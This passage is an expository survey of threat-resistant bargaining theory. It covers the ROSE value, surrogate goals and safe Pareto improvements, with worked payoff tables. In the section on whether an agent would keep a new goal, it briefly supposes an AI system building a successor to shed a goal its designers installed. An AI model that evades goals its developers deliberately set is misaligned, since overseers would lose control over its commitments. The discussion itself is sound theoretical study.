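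1. Give Bob a button that produces 8 for Alice and 4 for himself, and let him keep only those of his actions that give Alice at least 8. Here that leaves the one worth 10 and 2. Alice is now sure of at least 8 and Bob can guarantee himself 4. The largest total is 12, so they must get exactly 8 and 4.
2. Give Bob the power to destroy any amount of either party's payoff. By the last condition, the result stays the same.
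3. Restore the action worth 0 and 4. Bob could already produce this result by pressing the button and destroying 8 of Alice's payoff, so the action is redundant. The harmful action is redundant too, because he could press the button and destroy 108 of her payoff and 4 of his own.
4. Take away the button and the destructive power. Bob has lost options, so he can't get more than 4, but his favourite action still guarantees him 4. Since the parties waste nothing, Alice gets the remaining 8.

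Bob now has exactly the actions he started with.

### When both sides can act

If Alice can act too, the result may depend on who commits first, as it does in Chicken. Diffractor's solution is to imagine the game played in both orders and average the results. The party that moves first treats the other as someone who will simply do what is best for itself in response. The most that Alice can gain by moving first, S₁, is the largest value over all her actions of

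max(U₁ + U₂) − max U₂

where both maximums run over Bob's possible replies. She chooses an action and pays Bob just enough to give the reply that is best for the pair. Bob then makes an offer of his own. If Alice joins him in the plan with the largest total, M, he will make sure that she still gets S₁, and he will keep the remaining M − S₁. When Bob moves first, he gets S₂ and Alice gets M − S₂. Averaging the two orders gives the ROSE value:

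- Alice gets ½M + ½(S₁ − S₂)
- Bob gets ½M + ½(S₂ − S₁)

The CoCo value has the same form, except that it measures how far ahead each side would finish in a fight. ROSE measures how much surplus each side could extract by paying for cooperation, which destruction doesn't increase. If Alice moves first and burns 100 of Bob's payoff, the total and what Bob could get by acting for himself both fall by 100, so she can extract no more than before. In the running example, a threatener who can only do the damage outright gets 0 under ROSE, and the target keeps its 10.

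The second mover sees the probability of each action the first mover might take, but not which action is chosen. If it saw the action, then in a game such as matching pennies, whoever moved second would always win, and averaging the results of the two orders of play could leave a party with less than it could have guaranteed itself.

The rule also depends on a decision about where to stop the reasoning. Bob could try to influence Alice's first move by announcing how he will respond to it, Alice could respond to his announcement with a policy of her own, and so on. Diffractor argues that as this continues, each side's best plan becomes to promise the other as much harm as possible unless it gives in. ROSE avoids this by stopping at the first step. It therefore assumes away some of the behaviour that a threatener would like to use, and Diffractor has not derived it from more basic assumptions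 about how agents choose. (It can also be reached by starting from two sides that each use the policy of sometimes accepting unfair offers, and then splitting what they would have wasted.)

### Three or more parties

The obvious way to extend the rule to more than two parties uses the Shapley value, a standard method for dividing a group's earnings. Each member gets the average of what it adds on joining, taken over all the orders in which the members could join. A coalition's worth can be calculated by treating it as a single player facing everyone else and applying the two-party ROSE formula. This resists threats, but Diffractor found that it can give a party less than it could get by refusing to take part.

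The problem came to light in an example of a shared house with a bomb in it. The bomb counts as a player. It gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't, so someone must pay it a dollar to prevent an explosion that would cost the residents far more. When the residents split into two coalitions, whichever coalition includes the bomb has to pay the dollar. Adding the bomb therefore makes almost any coalition a dollar worse off. The Shapley value bases the bomb's share on this loss, so the bomb ends up with just above −1. It can secure 0 by exploding, so it explodes.

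The final version of ROSE keeps track of the order of moves inside each coalition as well. If the order is Alice, Bob and then Carol, the shares arise as follows:

1. Carol, who moves last, would do whatever is best for herself. Bob foresees this and pays her the least she will accept to do what is best for the two of them.
2. Alice pays Bob the least he will accept to work with her instead, allowing for what they will have to pay Carol. Alice chooses the action that leaves her with the most, and this is her share.
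3. Bob promises Alice that share if she will join him in doing what is best for the pair, and keeps what this adds.
4. Carol promises both of them their shares if everyone will follow the plan with the largest total, and keeps the rest.

A party's ROSE value is its average share over all possible orders in which the parties can move. The bomb can now demand payment from those who move after it, whichever side they are on, so it never gets less than 0. But with this change, we can no longer calculate a coalition's worth from a contest between two sides alone.

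### What the rule guarantees, and what it ignores

Diffractor proved that, for any number of parties, ROSE divides the largest possible total and gives each party at least its maximin payoff. The shares also stay the same if every party gains buttons that destroy the others' payoffs, even if one party's buttons are far more powerful than another's. This holds when pressing a button doesn't lower the presser's own payoff and does the same damage whatever anyone else does. Small changes in what the parties want produce only small changes in their shares.

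A less attractive property of ROSE is that no party can get more than its highest payoff in the game without side payments. Someone who can do others a lot of good without losing anything himself therefore earns almost nothing for it. A reader of the proposal gave the example of a baker who has already baked a loaf and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Under ROSE, Alice pays him one cent. If they had agreed on a price before he spent $1 on ingredients, she would have paid $1.01, leaving him a profit of one cent. In the two-action example, Alice keeps the whole gain of 8 that Bob makes possible by changing his action, whereas under CoCo they split it equally.

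In an ordinary sale, the seller does better than the baker. If he values an object at $5 and the buyer values it at $13, and they must agree on a price for the sale to happen, ROSE sets the price halfway, at $9. He does better because he can refuse to sell unless the buyer meets his price, but the same ability to attach conditions also lets threats influence the outcome again.

### Conditional threats

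A threatener normally promises harm only if the target refuses, and ROSE is not immune to threats of this kind.

In the running example, suppose the threatener has a new action, which commits it to doing the damage if the target keeps the asset and doing nothing if the target hands it over. If the threatener moves first, it chooses this action, and the target's best reply is to surrender the asset, which leaves the target with 0 and the threatener with 10. If the target moves first, it keeps the asset, worth 10, and the threatener gains nothing by doing harm. The average over the two orders is 5 each. Without the new action, the threatener would get 0.

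ROSE still limits what a threatener can gain. The threatener gets 5 whether the threatened damage is 30 or 300, while under CoCo it gets 14 and 149 respectively. Diffractor concludes that conditional threats are rewarded in proportion to what the threatener gets out of them, not how much they hurt the target. This removes the incentive to make a threat more destructive than necessary, but still leaves an incentive to make threats.

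It may be impossible to remove that incentive without also removing legitimate bargaining power. A seller who refuses to go below his price is also promising the buyer a worse outcome unless the buyer pays it. One reader gives the example of a person who will defend his gold against a thief. The defence makes stealing worse for the thief and has no effect if he stays away, so it has the form of a conditional threat, but nobody would want a rule that ignored it. To distinguish this defence from other threats, a rule would need a baseline for who owns the gold, and payoffs alone don't supply one.

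In a later comment on the proposal, Diffractor announced a candidate for a stronger rule that seemed to solve the problem, then reported that conditional threats worked against it too. The comment also mentions a second candidate that provably avoids the problem, though much work remains.

### Bargaining without side payments

Parties can't always pay each other, and their payoffs may not be in comparable units. ROSE can still apply if they use an imaginary currency. They pick a possible settlement where neither side can gain unless the other loses. The amount one side would have to give up there for the other to gain a little more sets an exchange rate. They then calculate the ROSE values as if they could pay each other at that rate. If the result matches the settlement they started with, that settlement is a ROSE equilibrium.

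Nobody has proved that every game has one. Diffractor proved a general existence theorem for rules that meet certain requirements, but ROSE fails the requirement that a party keep a positive share even when its own payoffs count for nothing at the chosen exchange rate, as long as it can still benefit others. Under ROSE, the others would give such a party only the minimum, which shrinks to nothing. Diffractor expected that the proof could be repaired.

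In a pure bargaining problem, where the parties either agree on a settlement or get their disagreement payoffs, an equilibrium of this kind is called a ROSE point. Diffractor reports two results about ROSE points. The first is that the disagreement point matters only when it limits what one side could demand before the other walked away.

In the running example, the target can walk away with 10 before the threat, so the threatener can't demand anything. After the threat, the target would rather surrender the asset than walk away, and the ROSE point becomes an equal split of 5 each. Raising the damage to 300 doesn't change this split, because the threatener could already demand the whole asset. The Nash bargaining solution gives the threatener the whole asset even when the damage is 30. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) shows that the Nash solution is closely related to the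 CoCo value. A similar division into cooperative and competitive parts picks it out from the rules that don't depend on the units in which the parties measure their payoffs.

The second result is that every ROSE point is at least as good for both sides as a random dictator, a rule that picks one party by lot and gives it its favourite outcome among those the other wouldn't rather walk away from. A graph of the possible settlements shows why, with Alice's payoff on one axis and Bob's on the other. The line that touches the settlements' outer edge at the ROSE point reaches Alice's highest payoff at one place and Bob's at another, and the ROSE point lies halfway between the two. No possible settlement lies beyond this line, so Alice's favourite gives Bob no more than the first place does, and Bob's favourite gives Alice no more than the second. The average of the two favourites is therefore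 no better than the ROSE point for either of them.

Suppose Alice's favourite outcome gives her 10 and Bob 0, Bob's favourite gives him 10 and her 0, and a compromise gives each of them 8. They can also draw lots between these outcomes. If a random dictator, either Alice or Bob, picks the outcome, each gets 5 on average. The compromise is a ROSE point, but so are two other settlements, one that gives Alice 8.75 and Bob 5, and one that gives Alice 5 and Bob 8.75. All three are at least as good for both parties as a random dictator, but Alice prefers the one that gives her 8.75 and Bob prefers the one that gives him 8.75.

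Diffractor suggests that the parties could bargain again over which ROSE point to use. Tossing a coin between Alice's favourite and Bob's would give each of them 6.875 on average, so the second round starts from a better lottery than the first. Each further round should leave less in dispute, and if a later round failed, the parties could keep the result of an earlier one. Diffractor has not proved that this process converges. A reader objected that one obstinate party could still threaten to destroy everything over the small amount still in dispute.

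## Surrogate goals: giving threats a harmless target

Refusing threats and adopting threat-resistant bargaining rules both reduce what a threatener can gain. A surrogate goal leaves that gain unchanged but redirects threats towards something of no value to the principal, the party the target's representative bargains for.

### Origins

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post the following year. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, independently considered a similar idea but concluded it would not work. Raub's 1990 work on "preference adaptation", which the Effective Altruism Foundation mentions in its research agenda on conflict between AI systems, is an earlier related idea. Raub studied how two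 players might change their own preferences to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each does better by betraying the other, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal.

In Baumann's example, an agent wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so an extortionist can demand her money by threatening to kill her. She makes herself care very strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. The extortionist can now demand the money by threatening to make the sphere. If she refuses and he makes it, she will regard this as a catastrophe but will still be alive.

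People can't easily change what they care about in this way, and Baumann thinks the method suits AI systems better. As a possible human parallel, which he calls debatable, he suggests that people who react strongly to the burning of a flag or a holy book may be defending a surrogate for the success of their country or religion.

### What changes in the running example

Suppose the target concedes with probability 0.6, and the threatener always carries out its threat if the target refuses. The threatener can threaten either to spend 2 on doing harm or to burn 2, and the target's representative responds to both threats the same way.

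| Threat | Threatener's average gain | Average loss to the target's principal |
|---|---|---|
| Spend 2 on harm | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18 |
| Burn 2 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The threatener expects 5.2 either way, while the principal's expected loss falls from 18 to 6. The target still loses the asset six times in ten. A surrogate goal therefore doesn't help a target that always concedes. For other targets, it saves 30 each time they refuse and the threatener carries out the threat.

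Surrogate goals therefore combine well with a policy of refusing threats. The main drawback of refusal is the harm done by threateners that ignore the policy. If those threateners burn money instead of doing harm, the target loses nothing by refusing. But a threatener that wants to do the harm for its own sake has no reason to switch to burning money.

Another advantage, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, is that the target doesn't need to know how strong its bargaining position is. To buy off the threatener with a fixed payment, it would have to estimate what the threatener could otherwise have extracted. With a surrogate goal, it only has to respond as it would have anyway.

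That is hard because the representative must treat the burning of 2 as a loss of 30, although its principal doesn't mind at all. A threatener that suspects the representative is also indifferent will go back to threatening real harm.

### Leaving ordinary behaviour alone

An agent with a new goal will normally spend some effort on it, at the expense of its other goals. For example, a representative that hated any burning of money might devote itself to preventing fires in other people's banks. Baumann's sphere avoids this problem because platinum spheres of that exact size hardly ever occur. He suggests making the object even rarer by specifying its temperature or giving it a complicated, irregular shape.

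The surrogate goal could also stay inactive until somebody makes a threat. The agent would then object to a sphere only if someone made it to carry out a threat. This requires a reliable way of detecting threats, and Baumann expects threats to be difficult to distinguish from offers of mutually beneficial trade. A target that commits to refusing threats faces the same difficulty.

If the trigger is reliable, the agent could even choose a surrogate that its principal would welcome, so that carrying out a threat would produce something close to an ideal outcome. But without the trigger, this agent would work to prevent what its principal most wants. Baumann considers this variant particularly brittle.

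### Keeping the two goals apart

A surrogate goal fails if one act can damage both it and the real goal. Someone who fears for her own life gains nothing by adopting "prevent murder" as a surrogate, because a threat to murder her is still a threat to both goals.

Even when the surrogate and real goals are unrelated, a threatener may threaten both at once to put more pressure on the target. In the running example, this would mean spending 2 on harm and burning another 2, which would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a concession from 60% to about 66%. Making the representative care more about the surrogate than about the real goal wouldn't rule this out. Baumann suggests a surrogate with no upper limit, so that a larger sphere is worse than a smaller one. A threatener that wants to increase the pressure can then make a bigger sphere or, in the example, burn 4 instead of 2, and has less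 reason to add real harm.

Some harmful acts also do more than punish. Baumann (2018), in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, gives the example of a fighter who claims to mind a light tap on the chest more than a punch in the face. The punch may knock him out and end the fight, which the tap can't do, so his opponent would have a reason to punch him even after believing the claim.

### Being believed

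Threateners choose what to threaten according to their beliefs about the target. If an agent really adopts a surrogate goal but the threatener thinks it is a ruse, the threatener will threaten the original goal. Baumann notes that the agent is then no worse off than before, because it still has its original goal and responds to threats against it as it always did.

An agent that only pretended to have a surrogate goal would do better than a sincere one, as long as threateners believed it, because it could refuse every surrogate threat without losing anything it cared about. Threateners can work this out, so they have reason to doubt sincere agents too. Once an agent does dread platinum spheres, it has a strong incentive to keep this secret, since revealing it invites threats. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier for an agent to announce the change before making it.

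We usually infer what someone values from what they do. For example, people go to great lengths to avoid dying, which shows that they value survival. But a well-designed surrogate goal has almost no effect on behaviour, so an observer who sees plenty of evidence for the real goal will see none for the surrogate. An agent could spend some resources on the surrogate to prove its sincerity, though this wastes part of what it is trying to protect.

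Baumann hopes that AI systems can avoid this trade-off. A threatener might be able to run a faithful simulation of the representative, and developers could build the surrogate goal in from the start. The Effective Altruism Foundation suggests zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods for proving one fact without revealing others. A representative could use one to prove that it has the surrogate goal without disclosing how it will answer a particular threat. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) are more cautious in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. They argue that a representative's decision-making must be highly transparent to show that it acts on altered preferences, and that this seems unachievable when the people with a stake in the outcome make the decisions in their own heads.

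### Neutrality towards threateners

A surrogate goal can make threats more attractive to the threatener. For instance, making a platinum sphere is legal, unlike making a death threat. Baumann calls such a change threatener-friendly. In the running example, if carrying out a surrogate threat reduced the threatener's payoff by only 0.5, the threatener's expected payoff would be 5.8 instead of 5.2. Threats would also become worthwhile against some targets that now concede too rarely. The target would suffer less from each threat but would probably face more of them.

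If the surrogate threat costs too much, threateners won't use it. At a cost of 5, the threatener would expect a payoff of 4 and would do better to threaten real harm. Baumann concludes that a surrogate goal should change the threatener's prospects as little as possible, which also avoids giving threateners a reason to punish those who adopt one.

This balance is hard to maintain because costs change. Better mining could make platinum spheres cheap, industrial demand could make them expensive, and the cost may differ between threateners. Baumann suggests a rule that picks a surrogate to suit the circumstances, so that threatening it is always about as easy as threatening the real goal. Burning money comes close to such a rule, because the threatener burns whatever it would have spent on doing harm. But it doesn't reproduce the legal risk or third-party anger that doing harm would bring.

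Baumann also considers an agent that declares that it cares about whatever surrogate goal it would choose if it could work out the details. Nobody can threaten a goal they can't identify, so a threatener would have to work out the details itself or go back to threatening the agent's real goal.

### Many agents at once

The agent in Baumann's example may have relatives who also want her to live, so a threat to kill her puts pressure on the whole family. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat to create the sphere she wants to prevent puts pressure on her alone, and the threatener may prefer the death threat because more people will give up resources to prevent it. If they all adopt the same surrogate goal, people whose interests only partly overlap may lose resources to threats that would otherwise have concerned someone else.

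Baumann's solution is for everyone to use one scheme for converting real goals into surrogates, so that surrogates are as similar to each other as the goals they stand for. A threat against a surrogate would then affect roughly the same people as the threat it replaces. He doesn't know how agents would agree on a scheme when the choice of surrogate is so arbitrary, and it isn't clear that they would keep to it. An agent might choose an unusual surrogate to attract fewer threats, or share a popular one with allies powerful enough to forbid threats against it.

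Threateners also judge individuals by what people in general care about. Someone in a fight punches his opponent in the face because everyone dislikes being punched there, without studying that particular opponent. If one person declares that he minds something else, it will make little difference unless much of the population says the same. Baumann thinks this may partly explain why surrogate goals are so rare in practice.

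### Concession equivalence

The Center on Long-Term Risk has since restated the central requirement in terms of how the target responds to threats. Its definition uses a cost ratio, here written r. A target's policy is r-concession-equivalent if, for every demand, the target is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its real goal that would cost the threatener r times as much to carry out. An agent can respond to threats this way without changing its preferences more broadly.

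When r is exactly 1, the threatener has no reason to prefer either threat and may still choose the harmful one. The surrogate threat should therefore be slightly more attractive, with r just above 1. If burning 1.9 affects the target as much as spending 2 on harm, the threatener expects 5.24 from the surrogate threat and 5.2 from the harmful one. This slightly weakens deterrence, because threats now become profitable when the target concedes 16.0% of the time instead of 16.7%. The change is then only approximately a safe Pareto improvement.

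Oesterheld and colleagues also describe breaking the tie by making the representative slightly less likely to give in to threats against the real goal. The drawback is that a threatener that overlooks the surrogate, perhaps through incompetence, will be refused more often than before, and any threat it then carries out will harm the real goal.

A larger r can compensate a threatener that isn't sure whether the surrogate goal is genuine, but only if its doubt is small. Suppose it thinks there is a 90% chance that the goal is genuine, and that otherwise the representative will never give in to a surrogate threat. It will prefer the surrogate threat only if it would lose less than about 0.43 by carrying it out, which means that r must be above 4.6. If it puts the chance below about 87%, no r is large enough, because even a surrogate threat that it could carry out without loss would gain it less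 than 5.2 on average.

The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that an agent should adopt its surrogate goal before making other bargaining commitments. An agent that already cares about the surrogate has something to lose by bargaining too hard. If it sets its demands first, knowing that future threats will be harmless, it has less reason to moderate them.

### When the threatener is unsure

If both sides knew exactly how attractive each threat was, a tiny advantage would be enough to draw threats to the surrogate. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, asks what happens when the threatener can only estimate this. He combines everything that makes a goal worth threatening, such as how much the target cares about it and what the threat costs to carry out, into a single quantity called vulnerability. Xᵢ is the threatener's estimate for the initial goal, Xₛ is its estimate for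 the surrogate, and U(x) is what it gains by threatening a goal of vulnerability x. It threatens the surrogate if

E[U(Xₛ)] > E[U(Xᵢ)]

where E stands for the average over the threatener's uncertainty. If U is a straight line, only the average vulnerabilities matter, and the surrogate needs just a slight edge. Otherwise the spread of the estimates matters too. Threateners usually know more about the real goal than about an invented one, so the surrogate is the riskier target. A threatener that likes risk may be drawn to it for that reason, while one that dislikes risk will stay with the goal it understands.

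Baumann works this out for lognormal estimates, whose logarithms follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Such estimates arise when many independent factors multiply together. If U(x) = xᵃ for some positive a, the condition becomes

μₛ + aσₛ²/2 > μᵢ + aσᵢ²/2

He also considers U(x) = 1 − 1/x, which describes a threatener that does very badly if the target turns out to be nearly invulnerable and gains little from extra vulnerability beyond a certain level. The condition is then

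μₛ − σₛ²/2 > μᵢ − σᵢ²/2

The table below applies these conditions to a threatener that knows the real goal's vulnerability exactly (σᵢ = 0) but is quite unsure of the surrogate's (σₛ = 1).

| U(x) | Average vulnerability the surrogate needs, compared with the real goal |
|---|---|
| x² | 0.61 times |
| x | 1 times |
| √x | 1.28 times |
| 1 − 1/x | 2.72 times |

In the last case the surrogate must be almost three times as vulnerable on average, so the target gives up a good deal of bargaining power. Reducing the threatener's uncertainty would reduce this loss, which is another reason to want a transparent representative. Baumann suspects that a target can influence μₛ more easily than σₛ, since the variance reflects the limits of the threatener's knowledge. He leaves open whether real threateners are cautious enough for the trade-off to be severe.

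### When the threatener knows its own costs

The threatener may also know things that the target doesn't, such as how its allies would react if it carried out a threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models this as a game in which the target first chooses whether to give in. If it does, it loses R and the threatener gains R. If it refuses, the threatener either backs down, which leaves both with 0, or carries out the threat, which gives the target −T and the threatener θ. Only the threatener knows θ, which may be positive if, for example, carrying out the threat earns it a useful reputation.

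The target should give in if the chance that θ is at least 0 exceeds R/T, which is Ellsberg's critical risk.

Once the target has a surrogate goal, which the model assumes everyone believes in, the threatener has a separate payoff for each kind of threat. It gets θₒ from carrying out a threat against the original goal and θₛ from carrying out one against the surrogate. It threatens the surrogate only if θₛ is greater than θₒ. If p is the probability that it carries out its threat, the surrogate saves the target's principal an average of

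p · T · P(θₛ > θₒ)

The target can raise this figure by making the surrogate cheaper to threaten, but that weakens its bargaining position. Baumann measures the effect with the Nash bargaining solution. If carrying out a threat costs the threatener C, and α is the threat's credibility on a scale from 0 to 1, the solution is the R that maximises

(αT − R)(αC + R)

which gives R = α(T − C)/2. Each unit taken off the threatener's cost therefore adds α/2 to what the target hands over, and the average bargaining loss is

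α · E[(θₛ − θₒ)⁺]/2

where the raised plus sign means that negative values count as zero.

In Baumann's example, θₒ and θₛ are normally distributed with variance 1 and means 0 and μ respectively, so μ measures how friendly the surrogate is to threateners. The table uses α = 1 and pT = 12, which corresponds to a damage of 30 that occurs with probability 0.4.

| μ | Chance that the threatener chooses the surrogate | Harm avoided | Bargaining loss | Net benefit |
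|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.0 | 0.3 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 76% | 9.1 | 0.6 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 92% | 11.1 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 98% | 11.8 | 1.5 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 12.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

A target can't have both a high chance of deflecting threats and a negligible bargaining loss. When the threatened harm is large, it should accept the loss and make the surrogate distinctly attractive. When the harm is small, the added concessions can outweigh the harm prevented. For example, if pT were 1, a surrogate with μ = 2 would prevent 0.92 of harm but lead to 1.03 in concessions.

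The model probably makes surrogate goals look somewhat better than they are. It assumes that the chance of a threatener carrying out its threat is independent of which goal it prefers to attack. But the threateners most willing to do real harm are those who lose little by doing it, and they are the least likely to switch to the surrogate goal. The model also starts after a threat has been made, so it leaves out any new threats that a surrogate more appealing to threateners would attract.

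### Would the agent keep the new goal?

Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would want to get rid of it. He was considering an AI system that contains a full description of human values. An extortionist could use the description to find the worst possible threat, and a single error that reversed the description's sign could make the system pursue the worst outcome. He tentatively proposed making the system regard one meaningless event as worse than anything else, namely the appearance of a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. But he then argued in the same Arbital article that such a paper would only ever appear because the system regards it as so bad, so the system could prevent the disaster most easily by building a successor that doesn't.

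The agent might also protect the surrogate with another surrogate. The platinum sphere now matters to it as much as its life once did, so it has the same reason to adopt a surrogate again. The Effective Altruism Foundation notes that each new surrogate has to be more attractive to threaten than the last, so a long series could leave the target much worse off than a single one would. In the running example, if each step reduced the cost of making the threat by 5%, 14 steps would roughly halve it, and threats would be profitable against any target that conceded more than about one time in 11.

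Yudkowsky suggests fixing this by choosing an event that the agent wouldn't otherwise care about but that would happen at least once without any threat. The agent then has a reason to keep the goal, because deleting it wouldn't stop the event. The event must be easy to prevent, and the agent must care only enough to spend a little effort preventing it. This gives up some of the non-interference that Baumann wanted, though the visible effort might help persuade threateners that the goal is real.

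Baumann accepts that the problem exists but doesn't think it's impossible to overcome. The agent could commit itself not to change its goals again, for instance by valuing its new goals for their own sake. He admits that it isn't clear how to do this, since a complete ban on changes would also block improvements that the agent has good reason to make. In the comments on his post, he adds that threateners might punish an agent for dropping its surrogate goal, because dropping it would improve the agent's bargaining position at their expense.

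A commenter there replies that a rule against editing the goal would leave other ways around it. The agent might change how it makes decisions so that extortion no longer works on it, or even destroy itself if it feared the spheres enough. Another commenter proposes making the surrogate about as hard to threaten as the things the agent originally feared most. The agent would then destroy itself over a surrogate threat only when its real goals would also have justified doing so.

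The dormant version may avoid part of the problem, because an agent that still has its original goals benefits from the trigger and seems to have no reason to remove it. An updateless agent may not need a new goal. If the best policy for its original goals is to treat threats to create platinum spheres as seriously as death threats, it will follow that policy when someone makes such a threat, even though it doesn't mind the spheres. An agent that reconsiders at that point will see that refusing does it no harm, and will concede only if something binds it to.

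## Safe Pareto improvements: making failed bargaining cheaper for everyone

A surrogate goal protects one party against threats. The same idea can help when both parties may make incompatible demands and neither is clearly the threatener. The parties can agree in advance to make a clash less damaging without changing either side's incentives to stand firm or give way. This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI).

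### Delegating without knowing the odds

In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) study games in which each principal has a representative play on its behalf. By default, each principal tells its representative to pursue the principal's own payoffs. The principals trust their representatives to play well, but can't or won't assign probabilities to what the representatives will do.

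This matters because many games have several equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no player would gain by changing only its own choice. Theorists have no agreed method for predicting which equilibrium the players will reach, or whether they will reach one at all. If two principals knew what delegation would bring them on average, they could agree on a lottery that gave each more. But if each expects its own representative to win, there may be no lottery that both would accept.

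The principals can change their instructions in two ways, by forbidding some actions and by telling the representatives to pursue payoffs that differ from the principals' own. The instructions are public and binding, and each principal can make its instructions depend on the other's.

### The Demand Game

Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each country's representative decides whether to demand the desert or refrain, and whether to raise an army or rely on the country's leader alone. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

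| Aliceland's choice | Bobbesia demands, army | Bobbesia refrains, army | Bobbesia demands, leader | Bobbesia refrains, leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, leader | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, leader | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off with an army, whatever the other does, so both representatives will raise armies. If both then demand the desert, the countries go to war.

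Suppose the countries forbid their representatives to raise armies and tell them to treat a clash between the two leaders as worth −3 to each country, although it is actually worth 1.

| Who demands the desert | Real payoffs with armies | Payoffs the representatives pursue without armies | Real payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
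| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives have as much reason to avoid a clash as before, so they should make the same demands. If they would have gone to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3, and in every other case the payoffs stay the same. For example, if each representative would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, war would have broken out one time in 16, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

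A ban on armies alone would not be safe in this sense. If the representatives pursued the real payoffs without armies, demanding would always be better than refraining, so both would demand and each country would get 1. A country whose representative would otherwise have won the desert would then get 1 instead of 2. To avoid this, the representatives have to treat the clash of leaders as a surrogate for war, responding to the prospect of it as they would to the prospect of war.

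Neither country can safely disarm alone, so each gives an instruction of the form "if the other side's instruction is the same as this one, play the modified game; otherwise, demand the desert with an army". Bobbesia can't gain by submitting anything else, because the most it can get against such an army is 0, and the modified game never gives it less than 0. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium, an equilibrium between instructions that can depend on each other's text. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that any SPI can arise in one if default play gives each principal at least its minimax payoff, the lowest that the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. The instructions might be contracts with human negotiators or computer programs that everyone can inspect.

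### The definition and its two assumptions

Let Γ be the original game and Γˢ the modified one. Π(Γ) is the outcome the representatives reach in Γ, and u gives the principals' real payoffs. Then Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if, for every principal,

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty

It is a strict SPI if at least one principal also has some chance of doing better.

To prove anything of this kind, we need to assume something about how the representatives' choices in different games are related. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions:

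- Representatives never choose a strictly dominated action, which is one that does worse than some other action whatever the other players do. Removing such an action doesn't affect how they play.
- Representatives play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if we can match up their actions so that each player's payoffs in one game are a positive multiple of its payoffs in the other, plus a constant. The assumption applies only after we have removed all dominated actions.

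Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by 2 or adding 4 to each doesn't change which outcomes the player prefers or which gambles it would accept. It only changes the scale, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

### Outcome correspondence

An outcome correspondence is a claim about how the results of two games are related. The notation Γ ~Φ Γ′ means that

Π(Γ′) ∈ Φ(Π(Γ)) with certainty

where Φ gives, for each outcome of Γ, the set of outcomes that could occur in Γ′. If that set is empty, the outcome never occurs in Γ. We can reverse these claims or chain them together. In the Demand Game, the chain is short:

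1. The actions without an army are dominated. Removing them leaves four outcomes, which the representatives reach in the same cases as before.
2. The remaining game is isomorphic to the modified game, with "demand with an army" matching "demand with a leader", and likewise for refraining.
3. War in the original game therefore corresponds to a clash of leaders in the modified game, and each of the other three outcomes corresponds to one with the same payoffs.
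4. The real payoffs are higher for the first pair and equal for the rest, so the modified game is an SPI.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this method is general. A modified game is an SPI if and only if some outcome correspondence links each original outcome only to outcomes that are at least as good for every principal. The "if" part follows from the definitions. For the "only if" part, suppose the modified game is an SPI, and let Φ link each original outcome to all the modified outcomes that are at least as good for every principal. The modified game's actual outcome must always be among them, so Φ is a valid outcome correspondence.

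### When only one side changes its instructions

In the Demand Game, both countries have to change their instructions. A surrogate goal requires only the target to change, and some SPIs are similarly one-sided. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with the Complicated Temptation Game, in which two players each deploy a robot. Each robot works on Project 1 or Project 2, and they do better if they choose the same one. They also share a resource that Robot 2 manages. Robot 1 can steal from it or refrain, and Robot 2 can restrict access or leave it free.

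Player 1 always gets more if Robot 1 steals. Robot 2 therefore controls access tightly, which makes both robots less efficient. If Player 1 commits Robot 1 not to steal, Robot 2 does better by leaving access unrestricted.

| Projects chosen | Default payoffs (Player 1, Player 2) | Payoffs after the commitment | Payoff Robot 1 pursues after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 4 |
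| Robot 1 chooses 1, Robot 2 chooses 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1 |
| Robot 1 chooses 2, Robot 2 chooses 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| Both choose 2 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 2 |

Both players gain in every row, but Player 1's payoffs rise by different amounts. If Robot 1 pursued the new payoffs directly, Player 2 might worry that the robots had become more likely to settle on Project 1. Player 1 therefore tells Robot 1 to keep using the default payoffs. Player 2's payoffs all rise by 1, so Robot 2 needs no new instructions.

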